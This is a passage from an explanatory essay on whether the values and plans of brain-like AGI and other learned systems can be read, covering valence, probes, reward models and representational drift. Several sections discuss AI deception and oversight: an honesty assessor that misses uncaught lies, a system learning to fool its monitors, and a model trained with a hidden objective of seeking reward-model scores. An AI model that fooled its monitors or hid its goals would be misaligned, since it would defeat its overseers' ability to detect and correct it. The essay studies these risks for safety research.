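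Naming the variables in advance doesn't guarantee that they represent what they're named for. The variable "there was a burglary" might come to track whether people would report a burglary. Bengio and colleagues assume that each variable has its intended meaning. They argue that a different meaning would make the evidence harder to compress, because the sentence has to relate consistently to its paraphrases and translations, to physical measurements, and to statements that contradict it. They recommend testing the assumption on any real system.

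The argument is plausible for burglaries, which leave broken windows as well as police reports. It is weaker for sincerity, where most of the evidence is what people say. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the Predictor might have beliefs it cannot put into sentences. Their safety argument depends mainly on training that never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, and it doesn't require full readability.

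So far, this is a design with proofs about it. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that turns ordinary text into properly labelled statements, but don't provide a finished method.

### Ruthenis's standalone world model

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, would let the machine choose its own concepts but make it write them in a language people can read. His *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a process that compresses a large amount of data into the shortest possible description, written in something like Python. The result would be a world model with no agent attached, which people could study to learn, for example, how to make AI safe.

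Ruthenis argues that the shortest description would also be well organised. A fact that applies in many places, such as what all cells have in common, would be stated only once, at a higher level. This is the same idea as Wentworth's natural abstractions. If Python were a clumsy language for describing the universe, the process would define a better one inside it. It should build that language in small steps that people could follow, rather than define it with a neural network, whose weights would all have to be written out. He compares reading the result to understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

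Some object that advanced world models are bound to be messy. Ruthenis replies that people already understand their own world models, by breaking complicated things into parts so that each step is simple enough to keep in mind. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can't always explain what they know. In Byrnes's example, a charismatic salesperson can't explain the rules of thumb they use to make sales. Ruthenis grants that people may understand parts of their world models only by intuition, but replies that a model as understandable as one's own would be good enough.

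Compression that only minimised length would also remove the labels that make the alarm network readable. Names take up space, so the shortest program would call the burglary *b* or give it no name at all. Ruthenis expects some of this "code-golfing", the programmers' game of writing the shortest possible code, and thinks practical adjustments can deal with it.

One commenter doubted that anyone could build a good world model without an agent that has goals, because a learner could study the wrinkles in shirts forever and needs goals to decide what is worth knowing. Ruthenis answered that people could choose the data, and that a good model can store general parts and combine them when someone needs a specific concept. This answer seems right for a narrow subject such as cell biology, but it leaves people to decide what matters.

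Another commenter, who works on program induction (getting computers to find programs that explain data), thought that the plan needed a revolution in that field. Ruthenis replied that someone in the age of horses might have thought that travelling at 120 km/h required a revolution in breeding. He plans to use different mathematics. He blames the failures of earlier symbolic systems on trying to learn by stepping from one symbolic model to another, whereas his process only has to end with a symbolic model.

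The commenter still couldn't see what the new method was. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, Ruthenis writes that he has done little work on how to divide raw data into usable examples, one of the three problems he says he must solve.

### Vague concepts and returning neural networks

Wentworth's point that models are hard to interpret because of what they have learned, rather than because they use matrices, applies to all these systems. A structured model that knew as much as a transformer would be enormous too. It would also have to handle words without sharp boundaries. For example, the variable "burglary" has to be true or false even when a teenager climbs through a neighbour's window to fetch a ball.

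Bengio and colleagues would turn statements of taste into statements about people, so that "red is the best colour" becomes a record that somebody said it. They want the Predictor to express ambiguity in a sentence as uncertainty. A probability of 50% for "burglary" could then reflect uncertainty about what happened, or only about whether the word applies to it. Developers could separate the two with more precise statements, but this would add many more variables.

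Structured world models also tend to rely on neural networks for whatever the structure can't handle. The system in *Code World Model* tracks the world in code but uses a neural video model to draw it. The Neural Theorizer, from *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), uses short programs to explain what it observes, but a neural network learns the basic instructions that make up those programs. An inspector could see that a program used instruction 12 and then instruction 5, but would still have to find out what those instructions do.

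In Scientist AI, the network does the inference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that the network's quick answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", and compares them to a physicist's intuitions about flowing water. But it argues that users could keep asking for more detailed explanations, and that the inference network does not need to be as readable as the theories behind it.

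That is reasonable as long as the network's answers follow from the theories. Developers could check this on small pieces of the model, where a computer can work out the exact answer, such as the 28% chance of a burglary after two phone calls. They couldn't run this check on questions that involve the whole model, because exact calculation takes too long there, which is why the designers used a neural network.

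## Can learned values show what the system wants?

People have to work out what a world model's contents mean, whatever its format. Valence would be easier to find, because a brain-like AGI would keep it in a known variable that programmers could log. It is therefore an obvious place to look for hidden goals. Claims about what people could learn from valence rest mostly on argument, chiefly Byrnes's, but recordings from animals and experiments on artificial networks test parts of that argument.

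### How a concept gets its valence

In *Valence Series: Introduction* (2023), Byrnes describes valence as the signal that decides whether a thought stays in mind or gives way to another. The next post, *Valence & Normativity* (2023, revised 2026), gives two main reasons why a thought might have a high valence. An innate drive may be making it high at that moment, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise, the brain guesses from the valence of similar past thoughts. It improves these guesses by the rule from the cake example, which credits whatever thought is active.

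The brain applies this rule with some restrictions. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea receives information about tastes but not sounds. Nausea also puts an animal off whatever it tasted a few hours earlier, apparently because neurons for taste stay in a special state for hours after they fire. One of Byrnes's readers had a brother who ate mushrooms, got carsick later that day and hated mushrooms from then on. The designers of an AGI would choose such restrictions, so they would know which parts of the world model could receive which kind of credit.

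Valence also spreads from one thought to another. When Byrnes first got a smartphone, he would take it out in order to check Twitter, and only the second half of that plan appealed to him. After a while he was reaching for the phone without knowing why. In a simple version of the learning rule, if thought *X* regularly leads to thought *Y*, then each time

Δv(X) = η (v(Y) − v(X))

Suppose that checking Twitter has a valence of 8, reaching for the phone starts at 0, and *η* is 0.25. The valence of reaching for the phone rises to 2 after one repetition and 3.5 after two.

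### Adding up a thought

Byrnes proposes that a thought has many pieces and that its valence is roughly a weighted sum of their valences. This is the Thought Assessor's equation again, where *wᵢ* is the valence of concept *i* and *zᵢ* is that concept's share of the thought.

Suppose that somebody who loves the moon imagines hanging a picture of it on the wall. The thought is 0.5 "the moon", which has a valence of 8, 0.3 "poster", which has a valence of 0, and 0.2 "white circle", which has a valence of 1. The total is

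0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2

The shares depend on what the person pays attention to. Byrnes can think of going to the gym as keeping a New Year's resolution, or as spending an hour somewhere loud and cold. If the resolution has a valence of 6 and the noise and cold have a valence of −5, a thought that is 70% resolution scores 2.7, and one that is 70% noise and cold scores −1.7. An inspector who logged only one of these thoughts would be wrong half the time about how the system valued the gym.

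### Working backwards

If the Thought Assessor for valence really computed a weighted sum, programmers could simply print its weights. If it were a more complicated network, they could estimate the valence of each concept from a log of thoughts:

| Thought | The moon | Poster | White circle | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poster of the moon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| The moon overhead | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
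| A poster of a white circle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These three equations have three unknowns, and their only solution is 8, 0 and 1. Solving for a million concepts would require at least a million thoughts that give independent equations. Byrnes suggests that humans have ten thoughts per second, and at that rate a system would have a million thoughts in about 28 hours.

Concepts that always occur together are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that the moon's share is 2.5 times the white circle's in every thought that contains either of them. The log then shows only that

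2.5 × v(moon) + v(circle) = 21

A system that loves the moon, with valences of 8 and 1, fits this equation, and so does a system that doesn't care about the moon but gives white circles a valence of 21. The inspectors would have to show a saved copy of the system a dinner plate and a crescent moon to find out which they had.

### Where the sum goes wrong

The thought of a supervillain's plan to blow up the moon includes the moon. If the moon's share of the thought is 0.6, it adds 4.8 to the total, so by this calculation someone who loves the moon should like the plan. Byrnes tentatively explains this case as a thought in two steps, in which the moon is present and then absent, so that the loss itself counts as bad.

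Many other thoughts raise the same problem. People who hate traffic like the idea of avoiding it, and people who hate an enemy enjoy imagining the enemy's defeat. Byrnes at first answered that "the enemy as the object of my righteous anger" is a separate concept with its own positive valence. A reader was not convinced, and the objection is a good one, because inventing a new concept for each exception can make any theory of this kind fit.

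In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote that part of *Valence & Normativity*. The revised version applies the sum only to the "valence guess", the brain's learned estimate. The actual valence usually equals the guess, but an innate drive can override it, and Byrnes thinks this explains the pleasure people take in an enemy's defeat. People who plan to avoid traffic may mostly be picturing a clear road. Byrnes is unsure of the details.

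In a machine, the guess and the actual valence would be two separate variables. Whenever they differed, inspectors would know that the Steering Subsystem had intervened, and they could look in its written code for the rule responsible. But they couldn't predict the system's reaction to a new plan by adding up the valences of its parts, because the sum would be wrong for plans to prevent, destroy or escape from something. Many of the plans that worry people about AGI are of this kind.

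### Liking a concept

It is clear what it means to think that a plan is good, since one can carry it out, but much less clear what it means to think that the moon or capitalism is good. *Valence & Normativity* treats a concept's valence as a learned rule of thumb that a plan is probably better the more it resembles the concept.

Byrnes and a friend agree on most questions of economic policy, but the word "capitalism" has a strongly positive valence for Byrnes and a strongly negative one for the friend. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, which offsets the difference in valence. An inspector who compared only their valences would expect them to vote differently. Inspectors can therefore learn little from valences without knowing the boundaries of the concepts they belong to, and those boundaries are in the world model.

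If nobody had identified the concept, inspectors would learn even less from its valence. They could infer from "Concept 48,213 has a valence of 8" only that the system cares about something. Valences could still help them decide what to study, starting with the few thousand concepts that the system cared about most. They would then face the usual difficulties in naming those concepts, including the pointers problem, in which a concept matches nothing in the world.

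People can also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker who wants to quit gives a positive valence to smoking and a negative one to "me, wanting to smoke". Whether the smoker lights up depends on which thoughts come to mind and how strong each valence is. If a friend asks what the smoker wants, the smoker will probably mention quitting, because thinking about how an answer will sound brings the second thought to mind. Byrnes therefore expects people's stated values to be nicer than their desires, even when the people are sincere. An AGI's answers about its own goals might be biased in the same way, but a log of its valences would at least include the desires the AGI left out.

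### Means and ends

Suppose inspectors find that an AGI assigns a high valence to "having more computing power". It may want the computers in order to cure Alzheimer's disease, or it may want them for their own sake, which would be much more alarming.

Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithms put a thought through the same computation whether it appeals as a means or as an end. As evidence, he mentions a survey in which some people said they cared about beautiful things existing, even deep underground where nobody would ever see them. He expects others to say that they have never thought about it and need a moment, which would be odd if their brains kept a list of final goals.

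The size of a valence would not be enough to tell ends from means either. By the rule above, the phone's valence never exceeds Twitter's, so ends should have the highest valences, but the gap shrinks with repetition. After 20 repetitions, the phone's valence is 7.97 and Twitter's is 8.

The auditing game with Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how an auditor can identify something a model values as a means and still miss its motive. Researchers had trained the model to seek high scores from the programs that score language models, and had taught it that those programs give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An auditor who reported only that the model liked chocolate would have been right, but would have missed that it liked chocolate as a way to get high scores.

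A better test is to make the end worthless and see whether the means still appeals. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this with rats in the early 1980s. They trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they ate the same food somewhere else. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, they pressed it less than healthy rats did. But Adams found that rats trained on the lever for much longer kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food. Inspectors could test a saved copy of an AGI the same way by setting the valence of "curing Alzheimer's" to zero. If the copy lost interest in computers, it had valued them as a means. If it stayed interested, it could value them as an end or just be acting from habit, and the programmers would need a record of how the valence arose to tell which.

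### Assessors for things people understand

A single total also hides conflict between evaluations. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013) distinguish "micro-valences", separate evaluations that can produce mixed feelings, from a "macro-valence" that combines them so that a person can compare options. A total of 1 might mean that the system barely cares about a plan, or that the plan scores 6 for satisfying curiosity and −5 for breaking a rule.

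If programmers gave each drive its own Thought Assessor, they would know how much of a thought's appeal came from curiosity and how much from, say, a drive to follow social norms. Byrnes points out that this would work even if nobody understood the thought. An AGI might like some mental trick because it helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with debugging code, and so on through ten more steps. The assessors would still show which drive the chain led back to.

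Developers could also add assessors that don't influence the system and are there only for people to read, each trained to predict a quantity that people understand. Byrnes imagines 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary, and thinks even ten million might add only 1% to the compute needed to run the system, though he doesn't know. He calls this "ersatz interpretability" because people can get answers only to the questions they thought to ask in advance.

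One of Byrnes's readers persuaded him to take the idea further. Byrnes had written that people could never do the Steering Subsystem's job because they would have to grade raw thoughts, which would be like judging how Magnus Carlsen is doing in a chess game from a printout of the connections in his brain. The reader replied that Carlsen's own Steering Subsystem doesn't understand chess either, and that people doing its job would read predictions of things they do understand, such as the Earth's future climate. Byrnes agreed and changed the text. He added that if the assessors reported honesty and rule-following, a person would hardly be needed to grade the results, since everybody knows that honesty is good.

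The honesty assessor is hard to train. A sweetness assessor can be corrected by signals from the tongue, but an honesty assessor has to be corrected by people, who don't always know whether a statement is a lie. Suppose that an AGI makes 1,000 statements during training, that 100 of them are lies, and that reviewers catch 60. An assessor that flags exactly those 60 matches the reviewers' labels perfectly. But it has learned to predict which lies get caught, so it rates the other 40, which people most needed to know about, as honest.

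Labelled videos of other people lying would avoid this, because their makers know who is lying. But the assessor would then learn the concept "Alice is deceiving Bob", which is different from "I am deceiving Bob". Byrnes calls this the "first-person problem" and has little hope for the solution he has sketched.

The system may also learn to fool its assessors. Its thought generator looks for thoughts with high valence, and it can find them by making good plans or by making plans that the assessors misjudge. Byrnes would keep the read-only assessors out of the reward function so that the system gains nothing directly from fooling them. Developers would remove that protection if they punished every thought that a monitor flagged.

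### A machine that loves human flourishing

In 2023, Byrnes proposed giving an AGI a desire by directly setting the valence of a concept, with "human flourishing" as his main example. He compares this to hearing the person you admire most say that the moon is wonderful. You might then start collecting moon trading cards, dream of going there and be horrified by a supervillain who threatened it, without having been taught each reaction separately.

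1. Developers train the AGI until it understands human language well enough to have the concept. They try to do this before it is able and willing to resist them, perhaps in a sealed-off environment.
2. They play it YouTube videos and note which parts of the world model are active when somebody says "human flourishing".
3. They check that they have the right concept, by studying when it is active and what it connects to.
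4. They give it a very high valence and set everything else to zero, or let the old valences fade gradually.

Letting them fade may be necessary, because an AGI that saw no appeal in recharging its battery would be useless. In principle it could recharge for the sake of human flourishing, but a real system would also need some habits.

Byrnes himself raises the obvious objection that the activity in step 2 might represent "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", or "a person saying them in a YouTube video". An AGI that valued one of these might fill the world with such videos. Byrnes replies "fair enough" and hopes that step 3 will fix the problem. Developers could show the AGI a silent film of a happy village, which should activate the right concept, and a recording of somebody reading the phrase from a vocabulary list, which should not. The AGI would also have to understand that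 videos are not real, which Byrnes thinks might require training it in a robot body.

Passing those tests would show that the concept worked on familiar cases, but the plan would apply it to a future nobody has seen. Byrnes gives examples of how that could go wrong. The AGI might stop people from ever changing, because changed people would match the concept less well, or it might prefer an endless game of *The Sims* to actual humans.

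Byrnes chose this target partly because it is easier to find than the alternatives. To find the concept "I am being helpful", he would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and an AGI that was only pretending would look the same from outside. He calls the plan "mediocre" and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. But it requires less from interpretability than most proposals, since people would have to understand one concept very well but not the rest of the world model.

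### Retargeting the search

Wentworth proposes something similar for AI in general in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Developers would find the AI's concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find the internal process that searches for plans, and make that concept the goal of the search. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the AI has a concept close enough to the intended one, and that training has produced a general search process that accepts different goals.

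A brain-like AGI would largely meet the second assumption, because programmers would write its learning and planning algorithms. Nobody knows whether such a process exists in a transformer.

A commenter on Wentworth's post raises a good objection, doubting that efficient systems search in this general way. A chess program such as Stockfish relies on specialised shortcuts for judging whether a position is winning. If its goal changed to having as many pawns as possible, most of those shortcuts would be useless. When another reader raised a similar objection, Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance in a maze helps in finding a route to any destination.

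The same reader also asked whether anyone with full access to an adult human's brain could retarget that person, and expected that nobody could. Wentworth expects that it would basically work, though the result would be "quite different from a human". As evidence that people can take on arbitrary goals, he cites a colleague whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he also says that most people spend most of their time acting on cached answers. This is a problem for Byrnes's plan too, because a trained AGI would have a huge number of learned valences on means to its old ends. Setting one new valence would leave them all in place, and wiping them out would make the AGI less capable until it had learned new ones.

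Wentworth accepts that a slightly wrong target could be fatal in a superintelligence. A critic in the comments adds that the plan gets no benefit from weak tools. A monitor that detects only that a system is thinking about pathogens is still useful as an alarm, but nobody could use it to choose a system's goal.

### Value signals in brains

According to the philosopher Peter Carruthers, researchers increasingly see valence as the "common currency" of intuitive decisions in humans and animals. In *On Valence*, he argues that valence represents how good something is for the animal, rather than being a command ("more of this!"). If he is right, a valence can be mistaken, as when a poison tastes sweet.

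Neuroscientists have found signals in the brain that behave much like such a currency. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving juice. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired at the light instead, and they paused if the juice failed to arrive. This resembles the error term *s − p* in the Thought Assessor's learning rule. The neurons therefore respond very little to a treat the animal fully expects, so someone who used their activity to measure desire would think the monkey had lost interest.

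The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, is a better place to look for value itself. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. The choices showed the relative value of the juices to each monkey, for example that one drop of the first was worth three drops of the second. Some neurons tracked the value of an offer on this scale, and others tracked the value of whatever the monkey chose. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis (2016) saw the activity switch back and forth between representing the two options while a monkey decided. In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa and other colleagues used weak electrical stimulation to raise the value of an offer, and the monkeys' choices shifted as predicted.

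These are some of the best readings of value in any learned system. But the neurons showed only how much the monkey wanted something. The experimenters knew what it was choosing between because they had put the two juices on the screen, and nobody would have a list of the options that an AGI was considering.

### A goal in a maze

Researchers have looked for goals in artificial agents too. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

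Three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the corner, predicted the agent's choice 82% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent had several goals and the situation determined which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 that showed where the cheese was. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, like a small map. When they changed one number on one of these maps, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, the agent often walked to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 maps worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that the researchers hadn't found.

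Another experiment is evidence against the idea that values simply add up. The researchers recorded how the activity changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this change made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. For the corner, adding the corresponding change had an effect, but subtracting it did not.

It is also unclear whether the edit changed a goal. A map of where the cheese is could equally well be a belief. An agent with a false belief would also walk to the wrong place, and subtracting the cheese signal often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. This distinction would be easier to study in a brain-like AGI, because its valences would be separate from its map.

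### Plans in a puzzle

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read the plans of an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get permanently stuck by pushing a box into a corner. The agent had learned from 250 million moves, without being given a world model or a planning procedure.

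The researchers guessed that the agent might keep track, for every square, of the direction from which it would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes trained for both did far better on the agent's internal activity than on the picture of the board. When drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting.

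To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the probes' directions to the agent's activity to mark the short route as "never" and steer the agent towards the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route, alongside results for random changes of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's own route | Random change | Route of a box | Random change |
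|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The result is strong, although random changes also diverted the agent about 30% of the time in most cases, and some random directions diverted it much more often than others. Bush and colleagues had the advantage of knowing which concepts a Sokoban player needs.

For a brain-like AGI, reading plans would complement reading valences, because a valence shows how much a thought appeals to the system and a plan shows what it is about to do. But neither shows why the thought appeals or why the system chose the plan. The Sokoban agent's arrows would look the same whether it wanted the boxes on the targets or just liked pushing them along that route.

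### Reading critics and reward models

A **critic** is the part of a learning agent that predicts future reward, so it is the closest existing thing to the valence assessor. Jacob Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied one in an agent that played CoinRun, a simple platform game. They traced the critic's estimate to objects on the screen and found that coins raised it and obstacles lowered it. When they edited the network so that the agent could not detect one type of obstacle, it ran into that type more often. They could interpret the network's features only if the agent had trained on a wide variety of levels. An AGI with broad experience might therefore be easier to interpret than one trained for a narrow job.

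Language models have something similar in **reward models**, networks that learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's answers. Brian Christian and colleagues (2025) gave ten of them questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. This is close to listing the valence of every concept. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the words quite differently, common words scored too high, and the scores depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

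In a 2026 follow-up, they found that a reward model's values depend partly on the language model it started from. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about warmth and relationships, even when the preference data and training were identical. Two brain-like AGIs with the same reward function might likewise come to want different things because they had first learned different world models.

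Shuyi Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that is easier to interpret. It passes its internal activity through a sparse autoencoder and computes the score as a weighted sum of the resulting features. Byrnes's additive model only approximates brains, but it describes this reward model exactly, and developers can change what the reward model favors by changing a weight. They still have to find out what each feature responds to, because a feature that seems to reward honesty might instead respond to a frank tone.

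## Would a reading stay valid while the system keeps learning?

Suppose that inspectors find a brain-like AGI's concept of human flourishing, confirm that it responds to the right films, and log a valence of 8. The AGI then works and learns for six months. Three kinds of change could make the inspectors' report wrong:

- The code for the concept could move. The AGI still has the concept, but different neurons represent it, and the old probe measures something else.
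- The concept itself could change, so that the label no longer describes it.
- The value could change. The AGI still has the same concept in the same place but no longer cares about it.

A transformer in ordinary use has none of these problems because its weights stay fixed. Most of what is known about moving codes comes from recordings of mice. For the other two changes, there are arguments and some experiments on language models that developers trained further.

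### Neurons that change what they respond to

In the brain, the neural code can change while behaviour stays the same, which is called representational drift. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice had already mastered a virtual T-shaped maze, in which white or black walls at the start showed which way to turn for a reward, and they kept doing the task almost perfectly. The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, which the mice seem to need for this task. When the researchers inhibited it in other mice, their success rate fell from about 85% to just above chance.

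Only about 7% of the neurons kept a consistent relationship to the task over 10 to 20 days. Most changes were gains or losses of a response, and fewer than 5% of neurons switched their preference from one type of trial to the other.

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) found that neural responses to odours also drift (*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, published in *Nature* in 2021). They recorded from the piriform cortex of six mice for 32 days and trained a classifier to identify odours from the first 200 milliseconds of activity after a sniff. Its accuracy fell from 74% on the first day to 33% on the last; guessing would have scored 25%. Mice that had learned to associate one odour with a shock kept fleeing from it, but the neural response to that odour drifted as fast as the responses to others. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift from about 0.9 to 0.4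 degrees a day, but it sped up again once the exposure stopped.

The largest of these studies is Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. Six mice walked around a figure-8 maze while a robot carried a microscope above their heads. Over 14 sessions in 47 days, the researchers recorded more than 110,000 neurons in four regions of the cortex, though they could match only about half of the cells between any two sessions. The activity at each place in the maze had an average correlation of 0.47 between neighbouring sessions and 0.12 between the first and last. When one region changed unusually much between two sessions, the others tended to as well.

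### How much of the drift is real?

Many neuroscientists first dismissed drift as a measurement error, because an electrode that slips starts recording different cells. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* describes a meeting where about 100 researchers voted on possible explanations. Five voted that drift was largely an artefact of measurement or poor analysis, but by the end of the meeting nobody still definitely thought so.

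A better objection is that the animal may have changed. In *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, Sadeh, Clopath and Palmer (2022) reanalysed recordings of mice that watched the same film clip in two blocks more than an hour apart. Neural activity changed most in mice whose pupils had changed size, a sign of altered arousal, and stayed fairly stable in mice that behaved much the same both times. Someone who looked only at the film and the neurons would have mistaken the effect of arousal for a change in how the neurons represent the film.

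This explanation works well for changes over an hour but less well for changes over weeks. When Peters and colleagues removed the effects of the mice's speed, their acceleration and the force they applied to the robot, the drift was only slightly slower. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* describes a 2025 virtual-reality experiment in which the drift continued even though sights, smells and behaviour were highly reproducible. According to IFLScience, only 164 of the 391 place cells (neurons that fire at a particular location) identified on the first day had the same preferred location on the fifth. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* also found that running and arousal could not explain the changes it measured over several days.

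Drift is real, but some reports have probably overstated it, and it is far from universal. In Marks and Goard's *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* (2021), the same region of the mouse brain had stable responses to simple striped patterns but drifting responses to natural films. According to The Transmitter, some neurons in monkeys kept the same responses to faces for up to a year.

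### Would a machine drift?

Some drift in brains happens because synapses form, disappear and change strength partly at random, even when the neurons are silent. In *Statistical learning and representational drift*, Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025) suggest that brains constantly relearn the regularities of their surroundings to keep this randomness from degrading what they know. A digital chip stores weights exactly, so a brain-like AGI would avoid this source of drift unless its programmers added it.

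It would not avoid drift caused by learning, the other main source. *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (2025) argues that drift is inevitable in a system that keeps storing memories, because new memories have to use some of the same synapses as old ones. When Driscoll and colleagues taught their mice new cues, neurons that had recently represented the old cues were disproportionately likely to come to represent the new ones.

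It is hard to predict how fast a machine's representations would drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) cites one theoretical study in which learning extra tasks sped up drift in artificial networks, and an experiment in which new environments slowed it down in mice. Some continual learning methods should reduce drift because they protect the weights that matter for old tasks, but others leave all the weights free to change. In brains, drift is generally faster in the hippocampus and the association areas of the cortex than in regions close to the senses or the muscles. If a brain-like AGI followed this pattern, its codes for edges and colours would be more stable than its codes for abstract things, which matter more to inspectors.

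### What an old probe would read

Let *d* be a direction of length 1 that represents deception, so that a probe along *d* reads *s* when deception is active at strength *s*. Now suppose that further learning rotates the direction by an angle *θ*, to *d′*. The old probe returns

d·(s d′) = s cos θ

After a rotation of 60 degrees, cos θ is 0.5 and the probe detects half the signal. At 90 degrees it detects none of it, no matter how deceptive the system is being.

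For comparison, a correlation is also the cosine of an angle, here between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's average. The correlations of 0.47 and 0.12 in the figure-8 maze correspond to angles of 62 and 83 degrees. Noise in the recordings makes these angles larger than the true rotation, but a developer could not attribute any of the angle to noise.

A weak signal might still be enough if little else affects the probe, but other concepts may have moved toward the old direction. Suppose deception starts as (1, 0) and poetry as (0, 1), and both rotate clockwise by 60 degrees. Deception is now (0.5, −0.87) and poetry is (0.87, 0.5). The old deception probe reads only the first number, so it now responds more strongly to poetry (0.87) than to deception (0.5).

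### Putting the reading back in place

The angle between deception and poetry has not changed in the example, which also suggests a repair. Eppler and colleagues compare this to dots painted on a chess pawn. When the pawn turns, every dot moves, but the distances between the dots stay the same.

Inspectors can use this if they have a set of **anchors**, fixed inputs that they show to the system before and after it learns. Let *aᵢ* be the old activity for anchor *i* and *bᵢ* the new activity. The inspectors look for the rotation *R* (possibly with a reflection) that makes this sum as small as possible:

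‖Ra₁ − b₁‖² + ‖Ra₂ − b₂‖² + …

They then replace the old probe *d* with *Rd*, which updates the deception probe without their having to catch the system lying again. For example, suppose the anchors are a poem and a recipe. The recipe's activity moves from (1, 1) to (1.37, −0.37), and the poem's moves from (0, 1) to (0.87, 0.5). The only rotation or reflection that produces both changes is a clockwise turn of 60 degrees, which takes the deception direction from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.87).

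Peters and colleagues did this with the 36 positions in their maze. Alignment raised the average correlation between sessions from 0.33 to 0.98, compared with 0.50 when they scrambled the positions. The similarities between positions had barely changed in 47 days.

Developers of a brain-like AGI could do the same thing far more thoroughly, because they could keep the old version and give both versions millions of identical inputs, which nobody can do with a mouse. But realignment can still fail in several ways.

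The anchors may not determine the whole rotation. In a system with *n* neurons, *k* anchors determine the rotation in at most *k* directions, and *n* could be in the billions. The alignment in mice was excellent for 36 places in one maze, but that result doesn't show that the same rotation would apply to a smell or a memory. Poems and recipes were enough in the example only because it had two dimensions.

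The drift may also not be a rotation. In the piriform cortex, Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities between very different odours changed too, and after a month they were approaching what scrambled labels would give. *Cortex-wide representational drift within different layers* (Pollak, 2026) likewise reports drift across the cortex at the level of whole populations, where many researchers had expected stability. If the similarities between representations change as they drift, knowing where a few representations moved doesn't tell you where the rest are.

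Finally, an anchor has to mean the same thing to the system both times. An AGI that has seen the same recipe every Monday for a year may come to represent it as "the Monday test".

Inspectors could instead keep retraining the probe. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the recordings from the T-shaped maze and found that a decoder could keep up with the drift if its weights changed by roughly 12–25% per session. A single decoder trained on several days also worked on all of those days, though slightly less well. But it may not work on later days. In the piriform cortex, training a classifier on several days did not help it with the days that followed.

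Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, point out that a decoder can keep up with drift more easily when it comes in abrupt jumps. If a few neurons change a lot while the rest stay the same, the decoder can detect which ones are inconsistent with the others and stop using them. In recordings from the parietal and visual cortex, they found that drift did not build up through small, evenly spread random steps.

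All these repairs need some independent information about what the system is representing. Researchers have this in a maze experiment because they always know where the mouse is. Labelled lies from an AGI would be scarce, so realignment with harmless anchors is the more promising approach for a deception probe.

### When the concept comes apart

Realignment assumes that the concept still exists. Byrnes worries that this might not be true of "human flourishing", the concept that his 2023 plan would give a very high valence. In ordinary life, health, happiness, freedom and friendship tend to occur together, so a system that learns from YouTube videos could easily represent them as one cluster. An AGI that knew more could think of futures in which they don't occur together, such as one where a drug keeps everyone happy but no one is free. It might then split "human flourishing" into several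 concepts.

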